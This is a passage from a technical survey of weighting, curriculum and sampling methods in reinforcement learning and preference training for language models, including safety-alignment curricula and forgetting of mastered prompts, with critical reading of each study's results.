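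They trained three Qwen3 base models on about 14,000 mathematics problems with automatic checking. At each run's best checkpoint, the new method raised pass@8 over GRPO from 50.7% to 55.7% for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, from 56.3% to 63.7% for 4 billion, and from 62.0% to 67.6% for 8 billion. In a smaller study on MATH, pass@1 on the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with an ordinary form of group DRO and 39.6% with the new method. The ordinary form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the new method spread it over about 24.

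However, this loss is GRPO's own loss plus a KL penalty, the signal that *Multi-Task GRPO* rejects as ambiguous. Consistent with that objection, the weights concentrated on bins where the model had found a correct answer within eight rollouts in 60% to 90% of recent attempts, not on the bins where it failed most. The method works more like a curriculum that favours prompts of intermediate difficulty than like worst-group training, which may be why it also improved overall performance.

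### Training tasks in sequence

Developers can avoid setting task weights by training on one task at a time. *Multi-Task GRPO* tested this on the nine-task mixture, with 240 steps each on Countdown, Zebra and ARC, in two orders. The best sequential run reached 41.1% on its worst task, compared with 46.3% for joint training with Multi-Task GRPO. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell once training moved on, and the size of the drop depended on the order.

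Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forgetting*, found less forgetting. They trained a text model and a vision-language model on five sequences of tasks with 0/1 rewards from automatic checks. Later training lowered accuracy on earlier tasks by 2.47 points on average, but final accuracy was only 88% of what joint training achieved. With sequential training, the models also learned each new task less well and had less of a head start on later tasks. The tasks within each sequence were related, which may explain the smaller loss, whereas arithmetic puzzles, logic puzzles and ARC have less in common. In the ten-task text sequence, 82% of task pairs had gradients pointing in broadly the same direction.

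Replacing some of the current task's prompts with prompts from earlier tasks closed the gap, bringing final accuracy to 103% of the joint-training level on average. The model had to generate new responses to the old prompts. On the ten algorithmic tasks, accuracy was 63.3% with new responses, 47.5% with stored ones and 49.9% with no replay. The average gain came entirely from the old prompts helping the model learn new tasks, as retention was slightly worse than without replay.

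### Rarity and difficulty

Multi-Task GRPO's first two experiments used the same number of training prompts for every task, so they tested difficulty, not rarity. A rare task is one with few prompts, and it can be easy or hard. Rare correct answers to a single prompt are a separate problem. Suppose a mixture has 950 prompts from a common task with a success rate of 0.6 and 50 prompts from a rare task. The table shows the rare task's share of the total weight under four schemes, ignoring the weights already built into GRPO.

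| Rare task's success rate | No reweighting | Each prompt weighted by $1-p$ | Equal weight per task | Strict max-min |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 5% | 9.5% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 5% | 1.3% | 50% | 0% |

Weighting each prompt by difficulty barely helps the hard rare task, because 950 moderately easy prompts still outweigh 50 hard ones. It also reduces the easy rare task's weight to almost nothing. Giving every task equal total weight protects both. Strict max-min training protects a rare task only while it is the worst-performing task, so an easy rare task also needs a guaranteed minimum share of the weight.

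Weighting by task fails when a rare skill is hidden inside a larger task. If 5% of a task's prompts have a success rate of 0.1 and the rest have 0.9, the task averages 0.86 and looks nearly mastered. Weighting each prompt by $1-p$, where $p$ is its success rate, would give the difficult 5% of prompts 32% of the total weight. Either developers must label the rare skill as a separate task, or the algorithm must also weight each prompt.

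A small task's success rate is also hard to estimate. If a batch of 256 prompts contains five from the rare task, and the model always solves half of that task's prompts and never solves the rest, the estimate has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Extra rollouts per prompt don't reduce this error, because it comes from which five prompts are in the batch. Averaging over many steps does, but the weights then react more slowly.

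A task missing from the training mixture receives no weight under any scheme, and the worst-task accuracy does not include it either. *Multi-Task GRPO* names robustness to such tasks as an open problem. Luo and colleagues measured mostly aligned gradients, which suggests that training on related tasks may help a missing one, but a developer can only find out by testing the missing task separately.

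### Weights based on frequency

One way to protect rare tasks is to make the weight depend on task frequency. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DISCO Balances the Scales*, trained small models on 4,000 prompts, 75% from one domain and about 8% from each of three others. The domains were mathematics, open questions, science questions and film-review sentiment, and the reward was 1 for an exact match. Their method, DISCO (unrelated to DisCO), multiplies each reward by a frequency weight and by $1/\hat p$. Because it does not divide by the standard deviation, its advantage in a mixed group equals Linear-R's advantage times the frequency weight.

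They compared three frequency weights, where $f$ is the domain's share of the prompts: $\log(1+1/f)$, its square, and $1/f$. The first gives each prompt in a rare domain about three times the weight of one in the dominant domain, which reduces the dominant domain's share of the total weight from 75% to about 50%. The other two give each rare-domain prompt about nine times the weight, which makes the domains' total weights roughly equal. The mildest weight had the best average accuracy on all three models, although on one of them the differences were at most 0.12 points.

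With this weight, DISCO had a higher average than both GRPO and Dr. GRPO on five of six models. The gain was largest on Qwen3-0.6B, from 36.5% with GRPO to 40.9%. When open questions dominated that model's training, accuracy rose from 57.9% to 82.6% on film reviews and from 22.3% to 35.7% on MATH. When mathematics dominated, accuracy on MATH fell from 43.4% to 41.7%, so the method partly traded accuracy on the dominant domain for accuracy on rare ones. The ablation on Qwen2.5-0.5B is hard to interpret because the frequency and difficulty weights each lowered the average slightly when used alone but raised it by 1.6 points together, and some of these differences may be noise.

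Vision-language models provide a clearer test. *TARS* (Park, Kim and Ro, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to name species, rewarding correct labels and, for crop pests, correctly placed boxes. All methods below started from the same supervised model. Each cell gives the score on rare classes, then the overall score.

| Method | Squirrel family (%) | Damselflies (%) | Birds (%) | Crop pests (F1, %) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
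| Before reinforcement learning | 42.9 / 57.4 | 43.5 / 57.0 | 65.8 / 78.2 | 23.8 / 48.9 |
| GRPO | 42.1 / 59.3 | 43.0 / 57.0 | 67.9 / 79.2 | 23.5 / 49.8 |
| DiVE-k (favours difficult images) | 45.2 / 59.3 | 40.6 / 56.5 | 66.0 / 78.2 | 26.6 / 49.5 |
| Equal sampling of classes | 52.4 / 62.0 | 47.8 / 57.5 | 71.3 / 79.3 | 31.2 / 49.6 |
| TARS | 48.4 / 62.7 | 46.4 / 59.0 | 70.7 / 79.9 | 27.7 / 50.7 |

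GRPO raised the overall score on three of the four datasets but slightly lowered the rare-class score on two of those three. Compared with GRPO, favouring difficult images helped rare classes on two datasets and hurt them on the other two. TARS multiplies a class's rarity by its error rate, raises the product to a power and divides by the median across classes. It then gives every class a weight of at least 1, so no class counts for less than under GRPO. TARS had the best overall score on all four datasets, but sampling all classes equally, which ignores difficulty, did better than TARS on rare classes in every one.

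### Overfitting a small group

A high weight on a small task makes the model train on the same few prompts repeatedly. If a task with 100 prompts makes up half of each 256-prompt batch for 720 steps, the model sees each prompt about 920 times. If the task had 10,000 prompts, the model would see each one about nine times. The model can memorise answers to the 100 prompts without getting better at the task.

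Memorisation also distorts adaptive weights, because it raises the training success rate and makes the task appear to need less help. Park and colleagues compared fixed TARS weights with ones recomputed from training accuracy after every pass through the data. On the squirrel dataset, rare-class accuracy was 48.4% with fixed weights and 46.8% with recomputed ones, while common classes did slightly better with recomputed weights. Park and colleagues suggest that the recomputed weights fell before the model had learned to recognise new images of the rare classes. The evidence is thin, because the percentages are consistent with 42 rare-class test images and three runs, which would make the difference two answers out of 126.

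Fixed weights do not fully avoid the problem, because TARS measures initial error rates on the images used to train the supervised model. A rare class that the model has memorised will look easy from the start. Measuring success on held-out prompts would be more reliable, but a task with only 100 prompts has few to set aside.

### Minority preferences

In preference training, the groups can be annotators who want different things. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed that a single reward model learns a weighted average of their preferences. If 80% of annotators choose response A nine times out of ten, and the other 20% choose B just as often, A wins 74% of comparisons. The reward model then scores A higher, and the minority's preference is lost. The paper also proved that the single reward must differ from a group's own reward by at least some amount, which grows as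 the group's share of annotators shrinks. In a GPT-2 experiment, the majority wanted positive film reviews and the minority wanted short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews without regard to length.

Their solution, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts annotators into groups, learns a reward model for each, and trains the language model to maximise the lowest of the groups' rewards. *MPO* (2025) notes that this is unstable and takes a lot of computation. Also, Bradley-Terry rewards are defined only up to an added constant, so which group has the lowest reward depends on how the developer aligns the groups' scales.

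Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, avoided separate reward models by minimising the worst group's DPO loss. (They also abbreviate their method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation.) After sampling a pair from group $g$ with loss $\ell$, the algorithm updates the group's weight,

$$\alpha_g \leftarrow \alpha_g\, \exp\!\Big(\eta\,\frac{N}{N_g}\,\ell\Big),$$

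and rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Here $N$ is the total number of pairs and $N_g$ the number from the group. The pair's gradient then gets the factor $\alpha_g N/N_g$. A group that supplies 5% of the pairs comes up 5% of the time, and the factor $N/N_g = 20$ makes up for this, so the remaining differences in weight reflect accumulated losses and not group size.

Simulations with two groups tested the effects of group size and difficulty separately. When only the sizes differed, weighting by inverse size gave part of the benefit of worst-group training. When the groups had equal sizes but different preferences, inverse-size weighting changed nothing, but worst-group training still helped.

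They then trained Gemma-2B on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using a variant of DPO with a squared-error loss. The prompt named the country, the preferred response was that country's most common answer, and the rejected response was another option chosen at random. Worst-group training improved accuracy for the worst group and narrowed the gap between groups. The second and fifth groups gained weight, which are Egypt and Japan if the numbering follows the order above. Japan had the most data. The experiment tests fairness only between countries, because the most common answer leaves out minorities within each country.

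Worst-group loss can also direct weight to the wrong group. If a group's members split evenly on every comparison, its average DPO loss cannot fall below 0.69, while one whose members agree 90% of the time can reach 0.33. The method will keep favouring the divided group even after the model has learned that group's preferences as well as possible. Comparing each group's loss with its own achievable minimum would solve this, but that minimum is usually unknown.

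Later work shows that the problem of under-represented groups persists and that weighting groups solves only part of it. *MixDPO* (2026) examined a 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO on two datasets of human preferences. Annotators from under-represented education groups tended to have smaller margins than average, which was not visible in the overall figure. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) does not change the sample weights and instead computes each response's advantage relative to the rewards of its own preference group. *TPO* (2026) argues that group DRO wrongly treats each group's distribution as fixed, since preferences and prompts can also shift within a group after training.

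Reweighting groups cannot remove a bias that all of them share. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) simulated annotators who on average favoured responses signed with a certain kind of name. After DPO, an initially balanced model gave the favoured kind of name a probability of 0.96. Their alternative estimates the annotators' bias towards a stated attribute and gives a pair less weight when that bias could explain the choice. It removed 81% to 95% of the shift, but someone first has to name the attribute and decide how often it should appear.

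## Ordering and sampling training data by difficulty

A weight scales an item's gradient after the model has processed it. Developers can instead change how often the model sees the item, or when. Suppose that 10% of prompts are hard and a developer wants them to supply half of each update. A weighting method draws prompts uniformly, then multiplies the gradients of hard prompts by 5 and those of the others by 0.56. A sampling method produces the same average update without scaling gradients, by drawing each hard prompt nine times as often as each of the others.

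In a batch of 256, the weighting method has about 26 hard prompts and the sampling method has 128, so if the gradients of single prompts are equally noisy, the weighted update has 2.8 times the variance of the sampled one. The weighting method also uses more compute on easy prompts, because it generates eight full rollouts for each one and then multiplies their gradient by a weight near zero, whereas the sampling method mostly skips these prompts. *CurES* also chooses how many rollouts to generate for each prompt. According to its analysis, the choice of prompts determines how fast training converges, and the allocation of rollouts affects how stable the gradient is.

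With weighting, a silent group adds nothing to the current update, but its prompt comes up again on the next pass through the data, when the model may be better. Sampling based on past success can lose this advantage. If the rule draws prompts in proportion to $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, a prompt whose first eight rollouts all fail gets a probability of zero, and the rule never draws it again. This happens to 66% of prompts with a true success rate of 0.05. Drawing a tenth of each batch uniformly from all prompts prevents permanent exclusion, but with 10,000 prompts and batches of 256, an excluded prompt then returns only about once in 390 steps.

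Sorting the data by difficulty can act as a hidden weight, even though it changes neither the items' assigned weights nor how often each item is used. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over a single pass, the first third of the data gets five ninths of the total step size and the last third gets one ninth. An easy-first order then gives the hardest third of the items one fifth as much influence as the easiest third.

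### Curri-DPO

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, applied a curriculum to DPO using datasets with four rated responses per prompt. They paired the best response with the worst (easy), the third-best (medium) and the second-best (hard). Their method, Curri-DPO, trains on the easy pairs from all prompts, then the medium pairs, then the hard ones. The model trained in each round becomes the reference model for the next.

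They trained Zephyr-7B on 5,000 UltraFeedback prompts with ratings from GPT-4, which also judged the results. MT-Bench scores are out of 10, and the other columns give win rates against the model before preference training.

| Training pairs and schedule | MT-Bench | Vicuna (%) | WizardLM (%) | UltraFeedback (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy pairs only | 7.08 | 93.2 | 83.4 | 82.9 |
| All pairs, shuffled | 6.91 | 84.3 | 74.7 | 79.3 |
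| All pairs, easy first, one run | 7.04 | 74.6 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| Easy first, three rounds, fixed reference | 6.94 | 85.0 | 81.6 | 83.2 |
| Curri-DPO (three rounds, updated reference) | 7.43 | 90.7 | 87.1 | 87.9 |

Sorting the pairs within one run lowered all three win rates. The gains came with the separate rounds, and above all with the updated reference model. DPO almost stops training on a pair once its margin is large. When the trained model becomes the reference, every margin returns to zero and every weight to 0.5, so learning restarts on every pair and the model can move further from where it began. A run with shuffled pairs and updated references would show how much the ordering adds.

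The pattern was similar with human ratings. On Mistral-7B and the OpenAssistant dataset, sorting within one run raised two of the four scores and lowered the other two, while the full method raised the WizardLM win rate from 65.2% with shuffled pairs to 81.8%.

Reversing the order of the rounds is a better test of whether order matters. Pattnaik and colleagues did this with Tulu, a 13-billion-parameter model. Easy-first training beat hard-first training by 5.0 points on the Vicuna test set, 5.5 on WizardLM and 3.3 on UltraFeedback. The Vicuna gap amounts to only four of 80 questions, but easy-first training did better on all three test sets.

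### Difficult prompts and close pairs

Curri-DPO ranks pairs only within each prompt. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) object that an "easy" pair from one prompt may be harder than a "hard" pair from another. A pair can be difficult because the prompt is complex or because the two responses are about equally good. Some DPO curricula score these two kinds of difficulty separately.

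Prompt complexity and the gap between the responses' ratings can give conflicting measures of a pair's difficulty. A correct and a wildly wrong answer to a long addition problem get very different ratings, but a model that cannot add may not be able to tell them apart. With two polite greetings, the prompt is trivial but the preference is nearly arbitrary. The designer therefore has to choose an order, for example all the clear pairs from simple to complex prompts and then the close ones. Delay probably helps more with the addition problem, which becomes learnable as the model improves, than with the greetings, because a near tie teaches little at any stage.

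*Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024) orders training pairs for image generation by a single measure of difficulty. A reward model ranks the images generated for each prompt, and training starts with the pairs ranked furthest apart.

### Keeping small-margin pairs

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, measured difficulty by the gap between the two responses' ratings. They first trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three difficulty levels, and win rates fell as the gap narrowed. This agrees with the argument for Selective DPO, which discards hard pairs. Pang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the drop in win rates to likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers the probability of both responses.

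Pang and colleagues keep the small-gap pairs but train on them with a different loss. Their method, MixDPO, first runs DPO on pairs with a gap of at least 0.5, starting with the largest gaps. It then fine-tunes the model to reproduce the preferred responses in the remaining 7,387 pairs, about 12% of the dataset, and ignores the rejected ones. The unrelated study of under-represented annotators also uses the name MixDPO. GPT-4.1 judged these results for Llama-3-8B.

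| Method | AlpacaEval length-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval raw (%) | Arena-Hard (%) | MT-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 | 5.94 |
| SimPO | 6.8 | 14.0 | 20.2 | 6.09 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 | 5.82 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 | 6.17 |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench but scored almost 4 points below DPO on Arena-Hard. On Mistral-7B, it raised the length-controlled win rate from 5.1% to 7.7% and left Arena-Hard almost unchanged. The benefit depended heavily on the threshold. When Pang and colleagues moved 18,653 pairs to the second stage, the length-controlled win rate on Llama fell to 6.5%. With 30,653 pairs, it was 3.8%, about the same as before preference training.

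These results challenge the advice to discard difficult pairs less than the title suggests, because both methods withhold the preference loss from the hardest pairs. MixDPO's second stage never uses the rejected response, so it also discards the comparison and benefits only from training on a well-written answer. Fine-tuning on the rejected responses instead would test whether the label matters at all. If the ratings are nearly equal, those responses might work about as well.

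The comparison with Selective DPO is also uncertain. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Selective DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 3.3%, compared with 19.5% for DPO, and a gap this large suggests that Selective DPO was run with unsuitable settings. The two methods also target different pairs, because Selective DPO ranks pairs by held-out loss rather than ratings.

Studies also disagree, though less, about whether order matters. Pang and colleagues got better results from pairs sorted from easy to hard than from shuffled ones, whereas Gao and colleagues found no difference once they had removed the harder half of the data. Perhaps sorting helps mainly by leaving hard pairs until late in training, when the learning rate is usually low.

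### Curricula for safety alignment

Kumar and colleagues tested five schedules for teaching models to refuse harmful requests with DPO. Their two data sources needed filtering first. In PKU-SafeRLHF, 82% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because annotators had only marked the safer of two, and in Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless comparisons, 87% of the rejected responses were safe. GPT-4o-mini filtered the combined 92,840 pairs down to 10,931 with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one.

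Kumar and colleagues started with versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen3-8B and Yi-1.5-9B without their original refusal training. To score a pair, they sampled the starting model's answer to the prompt and compared its sentence embedding with those of the pair's two responses. They classed a pair as easy if the model's answer was closer to the safe response than to the other.

They measured the share of harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini, on three benchmarks whose prompts differ from the training data. The table gives averages over the benchmarks and three training runs.

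| Schedule | Llama (%) | Qwen (%) | Yi (%) | Average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard DPO, shuffled | 22.2 | 38.1 | 10.3 | 23.5 |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 16.5 | 34.5 | 7.0 | 19.3 |
| Growing pool | 18.3 | 18.8 | 4.6 | 13.9 |
| Curri-DPO (three stages, shuffled within each) | 18.3 | 34.1 | 4.8 | 19.1 |
| Staged-Competence (three stages, growing pool within each) | 13.9 | 13.3 | 2.6 | 9.9 |

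Training on pairs in a fixed order cut harmful answers by about 4 points on average, and sampling from a growing pool of pairs cut them by more. At time $t$ of a run of length $T$, the pool contains approximately the easiest $\sqrt{t/T}$ of the data, so half of the pairs are eligible after a quarter of the run and all of them are eligible at the end.

This schedule also changes how often the model sees each pair. If every draw is uniform over the eligible pairs, a pair at relative difficulty $d$, with 0 the easiest and 1 the hardest, comes up in proportion to

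$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{d\tau}{\sqrt{\tau}} = 2(1-d),$$

where $\tau = t/T$. In five epochs, the model sees the easiest pairs about ten times and the hardest almost never. The easiest half supplies 75% of all draws. The growing pool is therefore a soft version of discarding hard pairs as well as an ordering, and a shuffled run with the same frequencies would show which of the two matters. Staged-Competence applies the pool separately within each third of the data, so the hardest third as a whole keeps its share.

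Staged-Competence also lowered the average success rate of five attack methods, from 37.4% with standard DPO to 20.9%. The rate of harmful answers fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in rare harm categories, which each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the others, about the same relative reduction.

General ability declined a little. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, fell by 0.9 to 3.0 points. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, fell by 3.2 points on Llama but rose slightly on the other two models. Refusals of harmless requests stayed below 2%. All schedules used the same learning rate and $\beta$, and Staged-Competence widened the margins to about 2.5 times those of standard DPO. Standard DPO with a weaker KL penalty might achieve part of the same effect, perhaps with a similar loss of ability.

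### Sampling prompts by success rate

Reinforcement learning used difficulty-based sampling before it was applied to language models. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) traces the idea to prioritised experience replay, which trained game-playing networks more often on the moments where their value predictions were most wrong. This method raised the median normalised score on Atari games from 48% to 106% and improved scores on 41 of 49 games.

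The *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025), which covers a reasoning model from Moonshot AI, describes two sampling methods for problems with 0/1 rewards. The first starts with easier problems, using labels such as school grade, because a weak model produces few correct answers to very hard ones. The second tracks each problem's success rate $s_i$ and draws problems in proportion to $1-s_i$. Kimi's developers say this second method sped up learning and improved overall performance. On average, sampling this way has the same effect as multiplying gradients by a focal factor with $\gamma = 1$.

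The difference in compute can be large. Suppose 10% of problems are impossible for the model, 30% have a success rate of 0.5, and 60% have a success rate of 0.9. Uniform sampling assigns 10% of rollouts to the impossible problems, while the $1-s_i$ rule assigns them 32%, and none of those rollouts provide a learning signal. A focal factor would leave that share at 10%.

Other rules avoid this by favouring the middle. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) divides problems into categories and favours those whose rollouts have the largest average absolute advantage, on the grounds that the advantage scales the gradient. With GRPO's normalisation and 0/1 rewards, a correct rollout has an absolute advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a wrong one $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, so the average is

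$$p\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} + (1-p)\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}} = 2\sqrt{p(1-p)}.$$

This is largest at $p = 0.5$ and is exactly twice GRPO's effective weight. The curriculum therefore gives extra rollouts to the problems that GRPO already emphasises. Multi-Task GRPO beat this curriculum and other baselines on worst-task accuracy.

VCRL, a variance-based curriculum that *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) cites, belongs to the same family. A 0/1 reward that equals 1 with probability $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, so variance ranks prompts in the same order as absolute advantage. The table shows how often a prompt would be drawn, relative to one with $p = 1/2$, if draws were exactly proportional to each measure.

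| Draws proportional to | Draws at $p = 0$ | Draws at $p = 1/8$ | Draws at $p = 7/8$ | Total weight under GRPO at $p = 1/8$ | Total weight under GRPO at $p = 7/8$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (uniform) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| $1-p$ | 2 | 1.75 | 0.25 | 1.16 | 0.17 |
| Absolute advantage | 0 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Variance | 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The last three rules never sample a prompt with an estimated success rate of 1 unless the developer adds some uniform sampling or a separate review of mastered prompts.

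### MRACL

When training uses several rewards, no single success rate measures a prompt's difficulty. In *MRACL*, Liu, Huo and colleagues (2026) give each prompt a list of average scores, one per reward, from four responses sampled before training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 15,000 UltraFeedback prompts and used a larger Qwen model to score truthfulness, helpfulness, uncertainty and instruction following from 0 to 10.

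MRACL computes a priority for each prompt from three quantities.

1. Capability distance is how far the prompt's scores are from the average over all prompts. Prompts near the average get priority, mostly early in training.
2. Optimisation direction gives priority to low but balanced scores, mostly late in training. The formula is $\lVert R \rVert/(\cos^2\theta + 0.5)$, where $R$ is the list of scores and $\theta$ is its angle from the line on which all scores are equal. Smaller values get priority.
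3. Recent change gives priority to prompts whose scores have just risen, throughout training.

With two rewards, scores of (3, 3) give a value of 2.8 in the second step, (6, 0) gives 6.0 and (8, 8) gives 7.5. The rule therefore ranks a prompt on which the model is equally weak on both rewards (3, 3) ahead of one on which its answers are helpful but false (6, 0), although the second may need correction more urgently. A bonus for rarely used prompts prevents any prompt from being dropped permanently, and the algorithm updates a prompt's scores whenever it trains on that prompt.

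Liu, Huo and colleagues report that MRACL converged 2.5 times as fast as training without a curriculum and 1.6 times as fast as DUMP, a curriculum based on the advantage. The initial scoring took about 2 hours and a training run about 10. If the speed-up refers to training steps, counting the scoring time lowers the 2.5 to about 1.7. MRACL also scored highest on six of seven standard benchmarks, including tests of factual accuracy and toxicity.

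### Easy, middle or hard first

A model's starting ability affects how many groups are silent, meaning that all their rollouts receive the same reward and provide no learning signal. With eight rollouts per group and a success rate of 0.01, a hard-first schedule generates about 13 groups for each usable one. If training on easier prompts first raises the success rate on those hard problems to 0.1, 57% of groups become usable. This argument for training weak models on easy prompts first holds only if practice on easy prompts improves performance on hard ones.

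The MRACL experiments compared several training data orders, starting from the same base model each time. The table gives average win rates against the base model, judged by DeepSeek-R1 on 200 prompts from each of two datasets.

| Curriculum | Step 50 (%) | Step 100 (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56.4 | 57.4 |
| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 54.8 | 56.9 |
| SpeedRL (medium success rates) | 56.0 | 60.9 |
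| DUMP (large advantages) | 55.4 | 60.0 |
| MRACL (average prompts, then low scores) | 59.1 | 63.1 |

The fixed easy-first order brought no benefit. On held-out UltraFeedback prompts, its judge scores rose quickly for about 40 steps, then fell as the training prompts became harder. The two curricula that favour prompts of middling difficulty finished about 3 points ahead of training without a curriculum, which is suggestive but not far outside the noise for 400 prompts. When Liu, Huo and colleagues reversed MRACL's schedule, putting low-scoring prompts first and average ones later, the model learned more slowly and ended up worse.

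Experiments with automatically checked answers are compatible with shifting towards hard prompts late in training. In the TinyZero runs of Heckel and colleagues, weights that favour hard prompts outperformed the alternatives only later in training. Those runs changed the weights, not the order of the data, so they do not show that a weak model needs easy prompts first.

Stronger starting models seem to gain less. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was already trained to follow instructions, MRACL's advantage shrank on easy and medium prompts but remained clear on hard ones. Heckel and colleagues likewise found no clear difference between weightings for models that could already reason, and Singh and colleagues got at most small gains from favouring prompts of medium difficulty.

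The benefit of a curriculum can depend separately on a model's size and on what it has already learned. In single runs on Qwen3 models without refusal training, the Staged-Competence curriculum reduced harmful answers by 1.6 points relative to standard DPO at 1.7 billion parameters, 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. The original releases already refused most harmful requests, so they had little room to improve.

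## What happens to mastered skills that lose weight

Difficulty weights and curricula both reduce the training signal from what the model already does well. They take little away from a mastered prompt, for which every rollout in the sampled group was correct, because such a group provides no training signal under any weighting. The weights have more effect on prompts that the model has almost mastered, and on the size of the updates from all other prompts.

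### How training on one prompt can undo another

All prompts share the same parameters. Suppose a training step changes the parameters by $\alpha \sum_j w_j g_j$, where $g_j$ is the update from prompt $j$, $w_j$ is its weight and $\alpha$ is the step size. To first order, the success rate of prompt $i$ then changes by

$$\Delta p_i \approx \alpha \sum_j w_j\, \langle \nabla_\theta\, p_i,\; g_j \rangle.$$

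The inner product in angle brackets is positive if training on prompt $j$ helps with prompt $i$ and negative if it hurts. If prompt $i$ is mastered, its own term is zero, so the result depends only on the other prompts. Doubling the weight of a hard prompt also doubles its side effects on other prompts.

The formula also suggests that prompts the model has mastered less thoroughly are more at risk. The gradient of a success rate contains the factor $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at $p = 0.5$, 0.09 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. Small updates should therefore barely change the success rate on a thoroughly mastered prompt. But at $p = 0.9$ the model still passes all of its rollouts in a group of eight 43% of the time, and the success rate is about nine times as sensitive to small updates as at $p = 0.99$.

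### How much the model loses

In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers and 16 rollouts per prompt. Mastered prompts grew to about a quarter of each batch. After one more training step, the model's accuracy on the prompts it had just mastered averaged about 95%.

Liao and colleagues attribute this drop to drift in the model, but luck can produce much of it. If success rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the prompts that the model solved in all 16 rollouts would have an average success rate of 17/18, or 94.4%, even if the model never changed. This selection effect is smaller in their data because success rates cluster near 0 and 1. Sampling the same prompts twice from the same model would measure the effect.

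The same problem affects the headline figure in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain* by Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026). They use the term correct-set turnover for the flow of problems into and out of the set the model can solve. When they retested mastered prompts with eight new rollouts, 269 of 1,275 reviews (21%) contained at least one failure. However, a prompt whose success rate stays at 97% would fail at least once in 22% of such reviews. The reviews also took place during a training run that used their remedy, so they do not measure forgetting under plain GRPO.

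Their validation data are more informative. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which accepts images and text, again with rewards from automatic checks. Under GRPO, validation accuracy levelled off after about 100 steps, while the number of problems the model had once solved but now got wrong kept rising. Part of that increase is also luck, since every extra evaluation gives the model another chance to solve a problem once. Qin and colleagues therefore sampled 64 answers to each of 700 validation problems before and after training.

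| Success rate before training | Problems | Mean accuracy before (%) | After GRPO (%) | After ReMind (%) | Problems that got worse under GRPO (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 240 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 9.6 | 0.0 |
| Up to 10% | 137 | 4.7 | 44.3 | 47.9 | 24.1 |
| 10–30% | 100 | 18.7 | 63.0 | 68.9 | 20.0 |
| 30–50% | 55 | 40.3 | 69.9 | 76.3 | 21.8 |
| 50–70% | 43 | 59.1 | 83.5 | 90.2 | 16.3 |
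| 70–90% | 38 | 80.6 | 85.9 | 88.3 | 21.1 |
| Above 90% | 87 | 98.1 | 97.8 | 98.1 | 12.6 |

The model lost almost nothing on problems it had mastered before training, as the factor $p(1-p)$ predicts. Most losses were on problems it had solved only occasionally. Of the 292 problems with an initial success rate above 0% and at most 50%, the model could no longer solve 32 at all after GRPO.

The best evidence that neglect itself causes regression comes from an experiment on timing. Starting from one checkpoint, Qin and colleagues reviewed the same mastered prompts either immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps, and measured how many still passed 16 rollouts out of 16. The delayed prompts did worse, and the gap grew with the delay. Sampling luck affects both conditions equally, so it cannot explain the gap. But the immediate-review copy of the model had already trained on the prompts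 by the time the delayed copy returned to them, so the gap combines regression from neglect with improvement from practice.

### ReMind

The remedy that Qin and colleagues propose, ReMind, builds reviews into the normal training loop.

1. When a new prompt passes all eight rollouts, the algorithm adds it to a queue with probability 0.25.
2. On every fifth step, the prompts that have waited longest replace 10% of the batch, so reviews make up about 2% of all training prompts.
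3. The model generates new rollouts for these prompts and trains on them as usual.
4. A prompt that passes every rollout leaves the queue. One with any failure goes to the back and returns later.

The method raised the average score on eight image-and-text benchmarks from 60.25 with GRPO to 64.06, a gain of 3.81 points. It also improved DAPO by 3.44 points. Three further ReMind runs scored between 64.16 and 64.21, so the result is repeatable. However, the GRPO figure appears to come from a single run, and the gain is overstated if that run was unusually weak.

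Raising the review budget above 2% did not help. The average was 64.06 at 2%, compared with 62.98 at 1%, 63.19 at 4% and 62.83 at 10%, all above GRPO. Reviews replace new prompts, and about four fifths of reviews end in a silent group, so at the 2% budget only about 0.4% of all training groups are reviews that supply a corrective gradient.

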